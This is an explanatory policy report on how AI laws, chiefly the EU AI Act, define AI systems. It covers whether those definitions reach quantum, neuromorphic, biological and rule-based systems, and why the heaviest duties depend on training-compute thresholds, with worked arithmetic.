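# Regulating Future Kinds of AI: Quantum AI, General Intelligence and the Limits of Rules Written for Machine Learning

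## What a new AI paradigm would be, and why lawmakers struggle with timing

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define the systems they cover. Lawmakers wrote most of those definitions when the leading kind of system was the large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A regulator may one day have to decide whether the same rules apply to an AI that works quite differently, such as one that runs on a quantum computer or keeps changing itself after its release.

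In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) questioned a technical assumption behind nearly every major rule on advanced AI then in force or in draft, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The assumption was that models improve mainly because developers train them on more data with more computing power.

### How developers make present systems

Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. Nearly all leading systems use a version of it called deep learning, in which a neural network passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network predicts well, though nobody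 has written down the rules it follows. Most leading systems share one network design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer's "attention" mechanism works out which parts of an input bear on the meaning of the other parts.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then refine it in post-training, where they now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects people's preferences. For mathematics or computer code, it can come from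 an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Computing power also matters after training, each time somebody uses the model. "Reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps uses more computing power but lets them solve harder problems.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the many techniques as mostly ways of harnessing an ability that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He thinks the techniques are less varied than they look from outside.

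### Scaling laws

Researchers use the model's loss to measure how well that process has gone. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, while one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

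Loss turns out to fall in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 adjustable weights to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As they increased model size, data or computing, loss came down along a smooth curve, so long as neither of the other two was holding it back. Such a curve is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

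L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), L∞ is a floor below which loss cannot go, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly loss falls toward the floor as compute grows. In practice α is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a simpler version without the floor, estimated it at about 0.05 for compute. On that curve, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss would take 2^20 (roughly a million) times the compute.

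Though poor, these returns were predictable, which suited regulators as well as investors. Caputo explains that a government could track which few companies were gathering the chips and energy for a large training run and estimate from those inputs roughly what kind of advance to expect.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that scaling laws lack the centuries of precise experiment that support physical laws, and that their exponents need not be universal. Loss is also only a proxy for what people care about. It tracks practical ability reasonably well, but models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody had forecast from it.

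In early 2025 many people in the field thought the gains from pretraining were running out. Caputo cited reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and the worry that good text is finite. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, when leading models were already using around 15 trillion. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, its 2022 model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

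In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as support for the title's claim, and it is hard to read them any other way. But they have limits. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, and the chart plots it against dates, so the chart alone cannot separate the effects of more compute and better methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The other half of Caputo's argument has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

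### Three kinds of change

In this report, an AI paradigm is the combination of hardware, learning method and source of progress that dominates AI at a given time. The present paradigm uses digital chips and neural networks that developers pretrain and then refine with reinforcement learning, and its progress comes largely from using more compute. Each of these parts can change separately. The growth of reasoning systems changed the source of progress while the chips and basic method stayed the same, and even that partial change weakened rules based only on the size of a training run.

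People use "new paradigm" for three quite different things, and a rule that copes with one of them may fail on another.

A new AI paradigm could come from different hardware. In quantum AI, a quantum computer does part of the learning or the inference (producing an answer). Brain-like, or "neuromorphic", chips keep memory and processing close together and pass signals as brief spikes, so most of the chip can sit idle most of the time. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States installed a neuromorphic research machine, SpiNNaker2, that can simulate more than 150 million neurons. Biological computers use living cells. The Australian company Cortical Labs began selling one for laboratory research in 2025, in which human neurons grow on a silicon chip.

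New hardware does not necessarily bring a new way of learning, since a neural network can in principle run on several kinds of machine. But it can still make a rule hard to apply. Laws count training compute in floating-point operations, and neither a spike in a neuromorphic chip nor a signal between living cells is a floating-point operation.

**Learning method.** Symbolic hybrids join a neural network to explicit logical rules. AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind described in February 2025, uses a language model to suggest extra lines and points for a geometry problem and a rule-based engine to deduce what follows. It solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. World models learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move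 through in real time.

A third idea is for models to keep learning after release. Developers already update models in use, by further fine-tuning or by connecting them to databases of recent facts, but the weights usually stay fixed between updates. In November 2025 Google researchers presented Hope, an experimental design in which parts of the network update at different speeds so that new learning overwrites less of the old. This may be the most difficult of the learning methods for regulators, because a safety test before release covers one set of weights and the public could be using a different set a month later.

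Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all kinds of cognitive work, though definitions differ. The term describes a system's capabilities and doesn't specify how it is built.

Quantum AI is a means of computing, while AGI is a level of ability, so neither is a further stage of the other. A small quantum program that sorts molecules into two groups would count as quantum AI but have no general ability. A system on ordinary chips might come to match people at most cognitive work without a quantum computer or a change of paradigm.

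The evidence a regulator would need differs too. An inspector could determine whether a company uses a quantum computer by examining the machine and the program, but inspecting hardware would not show whether a system is generally intelligent. That requires performance tests, and performance is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. So a legal duty triggered by the use of a quantum computer would apply to the molecule-sorter but not to the general system on ordinary chips.

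### Why the timing is hard

Lawmakers who understand these distinctions must still decide when to act. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still steer a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Most writers now call the problem the Collingridge dilemma.

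Lawmakers struggle with timing partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to particular people, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. So by the time the harms appear, a technology usually has customers and investors with a good deal to lose.

Most candidates for a new paradigm are at an early stage of development. A few laboratories work with computers made of living neurons, and steering this work now would be easy, but it is hard to know in which direction. Language models are much further along. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026. The report describes a version of the same dilemma, the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive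 evidence can leave societies exposed.

The pacing problem is a separate complaint, about speed. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of EU rules on AI, takes the idea from Larry Downes's book *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while legal, social and economic systems change in small steps. A law that takes years to pass may then describe a technology that has since changed. The phrase is also in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection that grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Its introduction compares many rules to a snapshot of something moving fast.

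American environmental law has a good example of a snapshot. In 1990 Congress imposed duties on areas with smoggy air that grew heavier the further an area exceeded the ozone standard of the day, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed both the number and the way of measuring it in 1997, the graded duties stopped making sense, and years of litigation and rewriting followed.

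In food law, the Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996.

Stories like these show that the pacing problem is real. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because people who write about it look for laws that aged badly and seldom count the ones that lasted.

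The two problems are easily confused, but they need different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but it still would not know what harm a self-updating model might do. If it waited, it would learn more, but the technology would become harder to change in the meantime.

Some lawyers reject the premise that new technology needs quick new law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the larger danger is the response to technology, because lawmakers in a hurry may sacrifice the durability and generality that let a law apply to everyone as circumstances change. The argument has some merit, since a ban on fraud applies equally to someone who cheats customers with a quantum computer and someone who does so by telephone, without needing amendment. But such a rule mostly operates after the harm is done. It does not require a developer to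 test a system before release, and a duty to test has to specify which systems it covers, which brings back the problem of definitions.

Collingridge thought control was possible, though much of the later literature gives the impression that he thought it hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. His remedies assume that decision-makers will make mistakes. He advised them to prefer choices they can reverse cheaply, keep several technical options available, and favour many small units over a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. The last recommendation is hard to apply to an industry that trains its models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at a time. Lawmakers can more easily make reversible choices, sometimes just by drafting a law differently. For example,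 Congress could have tied its smog duties to whatever ozone standard was in force and included a method for regrading each area when the standard changed.

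## How far legal definitions of AI reach beyond machine learning

A legal duty to test AI applies to a new kind of system only if the system meets the law's definition of AI. The EU's AI Act gives its definition in Article 3(1). A product outside that definition is not subject to the Act's bans, its duties for "high-risk" systems or its transparency rules, however much harm the product might do. The Act defines general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots, separately and sets separate duties for them.

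The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the fullest official interpretation of Article 3(1). They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But until a case reaches the court, regulators and companies have little other guidance.

### The seven elements

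The European Commission splits the definition into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) has some autonomy by design, (3) may adapt after deployment, (4) has explicit or implicit objectives, and (5) infers from its input how to generate (6) outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment. A system need not show all seven all the time, since some may appear only during development and others only in use.

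Most of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers hardware and software. In paragraph 13, the Commission also counts quantum computers, which process information in quantum states instead of ordinary bits, and "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". On this reading, a company could not avoid the Act just by changing its hardware.

To have autonomy, a system only needs to produce something that no person has exactly specified. A program that waits for someone to type in data and then works out an answer therefore qualifies, but a tool that people operate entirely by hand does not. Adaptiveness means learning in use, and the word "may" makes it optional, so the definition covers models with fixed weights as well as those that keep changing after release. Objectives can be explicit, such as a quantity for the system to minimise, or implicit,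 in which case people deduce them from its behaviour. The last two elements are also broad, because the surroundings that the system influences can be purely digital.

An ordinary spreadsheet would meet almost all of these elements. It runs on a machine and calculates totals without help, and those totals may change what a company buys. It falls outside the definition because it lacks the fifth element, inference. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker for the general point that conventional software can satisfy every element except this one.

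### What counts as inference

Under recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, "inference" includes both running a trained model to get an answer and deriving a model or algorithm from data. The European Commission therefore connects the phrase "infers how to" mainly with the period when developers build a system.

Recital 12 names two families of technique that make inference possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second family starts from facts and rules that people have written down. The Commission's examples include deduction engines, search and optimisation methods, and early expert systems that used doctors' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The wording allows for further families but excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

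Poretschkin, who works at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, grades learning systems by how strongly data shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs. This bears on the question of how strong that influence must be before a system counts as inferring.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fix the whole rule | A filter that lists last month's buyers |
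| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made structures to use | Automatic selection of variables from a list |
| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | A decision tree |
| 4 | Also the features by which the system represents its inputs | A deep neural network |

Systems at levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's idea of inference well, and those at level 0 do not fit it at all. Most of the argument is about level 1. Logistic regression estimates a probability p from facts about a person, x1, x2 and so on:

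p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …))

People choose this formula in advance and use the data only to set the numbers b0, b1, b2 and so on. A bank might use it to estimate how likely someone is to default on a loan, based on their income and late payments.

In paragraph 42, the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out the conflict and adds that regression models generally have nothing to do with speeding up an optimisation method, so it is unclear what the paragraph excludes. The threshold for inference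 lies somewhere above level 1 if regression models are excluded, but level 1 already meets it if fitting numbers to data is enough.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, takes the second view. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission separates adjustments that make a system compute better from adjustments to its model for making decisions. Logistic regression that helps decide who gets welfare benefits would involve the latter. The group also criticises two of the Commission's signs that a system is not AI: long use, which it called a "bizarre" sign, and performance that a basic statistical rule could match. ICCL was responding to a version from February 2025, but both signs are also in the text that the Commission adopted in July.

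ICCL's reading seems better. Lawmakers put credit scoring on the Act's high-risk list, and lenders often score people with logistic regression, so excluding that method from the definition of AI would leave much of the credit scoring they listed uncovered.

The European Commission also excludes a mix of other systems, including a learned model that speeds up part of a weather simulation, software that allocates satellite bandwidth, a sales dashboard, a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature, and a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions without having learned from data. Yet paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and the Commission does not explain how to tell whether a given search method is included or excluded.

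This is a serious gap for quantum computing because optimisation (finding the best of a very large number of combinations) is a leading proposed use of quantum computers. Although a quantum computer qualifies as a machine under paragraph 13, much of what people want to do with it may be outside the Act under paragraph 42.

### From a list of techniques to a functional test

The Commission's original 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with techniques from an annex that named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical and optimisation methods. It would plainly have covered a route optimiser, but it would have covered a dish of living neurons only if the dish counted as software.

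According to Poretschkin, the main complaint about the list was that it covered a great deal of conventional software, while others feared that it would miss future techniques and that nobody could update it quickly enough. A compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex and moved the techniques into two recitals, with logistic regression listed under machine learning. The final recital no longer mentions logistic regression, which is one reason people still argue about its status.

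The wording that replaced the list closely follows that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Its November 2023 revision dropped that phrase, allowed for implicit objectives and added that the system infers how to generate outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that most definitions in regulations and standards descend from the OECD's work, which has made laws more alike across borders but also spread the same ambiguities.

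In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 borrows from the OECD's 2019 definition, including its reference to human-defined objectives. It adds that AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. If a court treated these steps as requirements, a program made of hand-written rules would fall outside the definition, because people made its model. If the steps are only descriptive, the rest of the definition covers almost any program that recommends something. The statute mainly organises federal research, so companies have had little reason to dispute the definition.

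South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, first defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It then defines an AI system as a system based on AI that infers outputs for given objectives, with varying autonomy and adaptability. The second definition resembles the OECD's, but the first has no counterpart in the EU Act. The word "electronic" fits silicon chips, but it fits quantum computers that work with light less well and may not fit living cells at all. The EU and American phrase "machine-based" is more likely to cover unfamiliar hardware.

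### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a quantum computer. The machine qualifies under paragraph 13. The system also meets the other requirements, except inference, because it works out each score by itself, its objective is to predict defaults, and a score can decide whether somebody gets a mortgage.

Whether the bank's system infers depends on what the quantum computer does. In a quantum kernel method, the computer measures how similar a new applicant is to past borrowers, and the data determine the shape of the rule. Poretschkin puts kernel methods at level 3, so this version is AI. But the bank might use the computer only to fit a logistic regression faster. That looks a lot like speeding up a traditional method, which paragraph 42 excludes, though under ICCL's argument it would still count as AI because the result is a model for deciding about people. The test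 of whether a system has been in use for many years doesn't settle the question, because the bank would be running an old formula on a new machine.

Poretschkin would also consider the whole workflow, not just the formula. Before fitting a model, lenders commonly sort a variable such as income into bands. If software chooses the bands from the data, more of the rule comes from the data than if an expert sets them by hand.

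A credit scorer that counts as an AI system will usually be high-risk too, since Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. A similar model that a bank uses only to calculate the risk of its loan portfolio for capital rules is typically outside this entry. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet the definition of AI in Article 3(1) before it can be classified as high-risk, and the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper welcomes the draft's clearer account of creditworthiness but reports that financial companies often struggle to decide whether their existing tools are AI at all.

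A delivery company's quantum route optimiser is harder to classify. Suppose engineers write a formula that scores any set of routes on distance, fuel and late parcels, and the quantum computer searches for the set with the best score. This fits much of the Act's definition, because the optimiser is a machine, nobody specifies the routes, the formula is an explicit objective, and the output sends vans around a city. But it has learned nothing from data. It could count as AI only as a search and optimisation method under paragraph 39, and a regulator could just as easily exclude it under paragraph 42, or as a "classical heuristic", a shortcut for finding good approximate answers. It is probably outside the Act, but this is not certain.

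The closest comparison is the satellite software, which the European Commission does not count as an AI system and describes as performing about as well as established methods. If the exclusion depends on that performance, a quantum optimiser that performs much better, as its buyers would hope, might count as an AI system without any change to its design. Adding machine learning would not necessarily make the optimiser an AI system, since the satellite software can use a learned model to predict network traffic and is still excluded.

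Whether the optimiser counts as AI matters little for plain routing, because the Act imposes no duties on the great majority of AI systems. But the company might also use the optimiser to allocate work among its drivers according to their past behaviour. Annex III lists that use as high-risk, and the Act would protect the drivers only if the optimiser met its definition of AI.

Devices that use living neurons are easier to classify. A company might grow human neurons on a chip, as Cortical Labs does, and train them with electrical feedback to recognise a faulty motor from its vibrations. The cells provide computational capacity, so the device is machine-based under paragraph 13. Their connections change in response to signals until the device gives useful answers, which is learning from data even if nobody could write out the learned rule. The company sets the objective through the feedback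 it chooses. The cells may keep changing in use, which the Act allows for but doesn't require. On these facts, the device is an AI system.

The limits of that conclusion are less clear. A sniffer dog also uses biological tissue to turn inputs into useful outputs, but it presumably falls outside the Act because nobody builds it with machines or runs it on one. A device made mostly of tissue with a few electrodes would fall somewhere in between, and the Commission gives no test for it. The question is not urgent, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and most current devices of this kind are laboratory equipment.

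The last and oldest of the four technologies is a program made up entirely of rules that people wrote. An asylum office could use one to decide applications, and it would have autonomy, objectives and very serious effects. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, nevertheless conclude that the Act would not cover it, because it applies a method that people gave it and does not infer how to decide. The Act would cover a program that learned its method from past cases. They note that some legal scholars object to this gap. Krönke, for example, argues that complex rule systems can be as opaque as other AI and should come under the Act.

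Whether a rule-based program counts as AI is clear enough when it follows a short list of fixed rules. It becomes less clear as the rules multiply and an engine chains them together to reach conclusions that no official wrote down. The European Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI in paragraph 39, then refers in paragraph 55 to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. AI coding tools add a newer complication, because if officials ask a language model to draft the rules, natural persons have arguably not "solely" defined them, even if the finished program is identical to one that a civil servant typed.

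### Is technology neutrality worth it?

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should regulate functions and effects rather than particular techniques. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) argues that legislation should be abstract enough to last when the technology changes, but specific enough for people to tell what it requires. The right balance depends on the rule's goal, how unstable the technology is and how urgently people need legal certainty.

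The principle works well for hardware in the AI Act. The Commission needed only one sentence of guidance to include quantum and biological machines, without a parliamentary vote. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls the Act's definition future-proof and thinks it "easily covers" language models and symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. The asylum program suggests that this overstates the definition's reach.

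Courts can sometimes extend existing legal terms to new technologies. Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court applied an old legal term for property to electricity. The judges reasoned that the provision was meant to protect people's assets, and that electricity has value and can be controlled, transferred and accumulated. But it took a court case to settle the question, so this approach is little help to a developer with a product to release.

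Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complains that people who recommend neutrality mean different things by it, and questions whether it achieves what legislators want. The term is still used in different senses. Ludvigsen praises the AI Act as neutral, while *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, treats neutrality as a reason not to regulate AI as such. A legislature can avoid this ambiguity by specifying which things it means to treat alike. For example, it can treat all computing hardware alike without having to treat AI like every other product.

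Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defended the opposite approach, laws that name specific technologies, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). Part of his case is that it is useful for such laws to go out of date. When a new technology falls outside a law's wording, legislators have to reconsider how much power the police should have, whereas a neutral law applies the old rules to it without a debate. The argument is persuasive for laws that give powers to the state. But when a law is meant to protect people from a product, this approach leaves them unprotected until legislators act, and legislators can take decades to revisit an outdated law, as they did with the Delaney Clause.

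Almada (2024) argues in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* that technology-neutral rules hand over power, because somebody else must later decide what the law requires of each technology. Article 3(1) fits this account closely. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the word "infers". Commission officials then decided that living cells can count as AI systems and that some satellite software does not. Companies now apply those views to their own products, and the court may eventually overrule both the Commission and the companies. *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, also by Almada, draws attention to who exercises such powers and what safeguards apply. The Commission's guidelines went through a public consultation, which is a modest safeguard for a decision about the scope of the whole Act. A list of techniques would not remove the problem, since someone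 would still have to decide what belonged on it.

Vague rules are hardest on small companies. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares a rule that requires a certain component, which any company can follow, with a performance standard, which may leave a company guessing what technology would comply. Some regulators respond by adding examples to the neutral rule. The Commission did this too. Its spam filter and robot arm are helpful examples of AI, but its satellite example adds to the vagueness. Koops proposes combining abstract rules with concrete ones at a lower level and evaluating them periodically. That would be fairly easy here, because the Commission could state in revised guidelines when a search method counts as AI, without amending the Act.

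Another objection, which better examples would not fully answer, is that "inference" fits almost any program. Hermanns and colleagues note that every program can be said to use logic to infer something from a symbolic representation of its task. Read literally, the recital's second family of techniques would then cover all software. They propose a narrower reading, in which a system must infer how to generate its outputs, not just the outputs themselves. This sensibly excludes compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, however complex they are.

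Under the narrower reading, however, Hermanns and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a purely logic-based system that would qualify as AI, and the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea that one could exist. If they are right, the definition would apply to any hardware but cover little besides systems that learn from data, and it would exclude most of the expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. Hermanns and colleagues add that many programmers will never face this problem, because most of the systems in question learn from data in some way. That is a fair point about present products, but it does not resolve the problem for a future paradigm that reasons from written knowledge instead.

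## Why the strictest duties depend on training compute

The AI Act's duties for AI systems depend on what people use them for, and most systems are subject to none. Lawmakers could therefore define AI broadly enough to include unfamiliar machines without imposing much on the people who build them.

This arrangement relies on each system having a recognisable use. One customer may use a large language model to draft a letter and another may use it to search a bank's software for weaknesses, and the developer cannot know beforehand what people will do with it. To put duties on the developer, lawmakers needed another way to pick out the models that matter most. The EU, California and, for about fifteen months, the US federal government all used training compute.

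### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the Council's position followed in early December with provisions on "general purpose AI systems". In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on a chapter about "general-purpose AI models", with light duties for all of them and heavier duties for the most advanced. The EU published the Act in July 2024.

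Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. The word "including" makes self-supervision an example, so a general model that learned entirely by trial and reward could still qualify. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

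Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-source ones. Their providers must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the models and the machines they run on from attack.

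### The thresholds in current law

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also put a model in this class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

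That figure has not changed. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed many deadlines, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 51. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU Commission* (2025).

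The Act has no compute threshold for the wider class of general-purpose models, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its original examples came from academics and non-profit researchers, whom it did not think the Act should cover.

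The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations to turn speech into text passes it but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. Chess and weather models trained with the same amount of compute fail it, since they produce neither language nor pictures from text. More importantly for a new paradigm, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks well. A capable robot controller that produced movements and no words could qualify this way.

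In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Companies developing models above it had to give the government their plans, their measures for protecting the model's weights, and the results of "red-teaming", or adversarial tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

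California adopted the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

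| Rule | Compute line | What follows above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 floating-point operations | Presumption of systemic risk and the heavier duties | In force, unchanged by the 2026 amendments |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 floating-point operations, plus language, image or video output | Probable status as a general-purpose model | In use, not binding |
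| California's SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Public reports and incident reporting, with more for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The American texts count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point operations. Read literally, the EU's presumption counts only floating-point operations, so it would not cover a model trained with integer arithmetic.

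### Why lawmakers chose compute

The Commission uses training compute in its test for general models because it did not think anyone could precisely list the capabilities that make a model general, and because many companies needed a condition they could check easily. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach "at present".

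Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for basing the strictest duties on training compute. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, but a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and has to do so anyway to budget for the chips. A regulator can therefore learn about a model before anyone uses it and require precautions during training, such as security against theft.

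Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might adjust a model to score just below a benchmark limit without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same training method makes the model worse. A cloud company can measure how heavily a customer uses its chips without seeing the customer's code or data.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so compute thresholds can exempt small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rather optimistic rental price. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one run. If the threshold stays fixed, this protection weakens over time, because the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $700,000 after seven years.

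Training compute is indirectly related to risk. It predicts a model's loss, loss roughly predicts the model's capabilities, and capabilities affect risk. Capabilities are only loosely related to risk, because the risk from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that this makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

### The arithmetic

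For a language model, a standard approximation gives training compute C from the number of parameters N (the adjustable weights) and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, as many recent ones do, N is the number of parameters in that part.

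A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the EU's line. With 112 billion parameters it would be just over. It is very unlikely that those 12 billion parameters would make a safe model dangerous, but any numerical line has this problem, and speed limits have it too.

Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Caputo asked whether the definition of a general-purpose model covered older systems such as GPT-3 or GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The same formula puts its training at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-3 passes the Commission's test. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of the parameters and falls well short.

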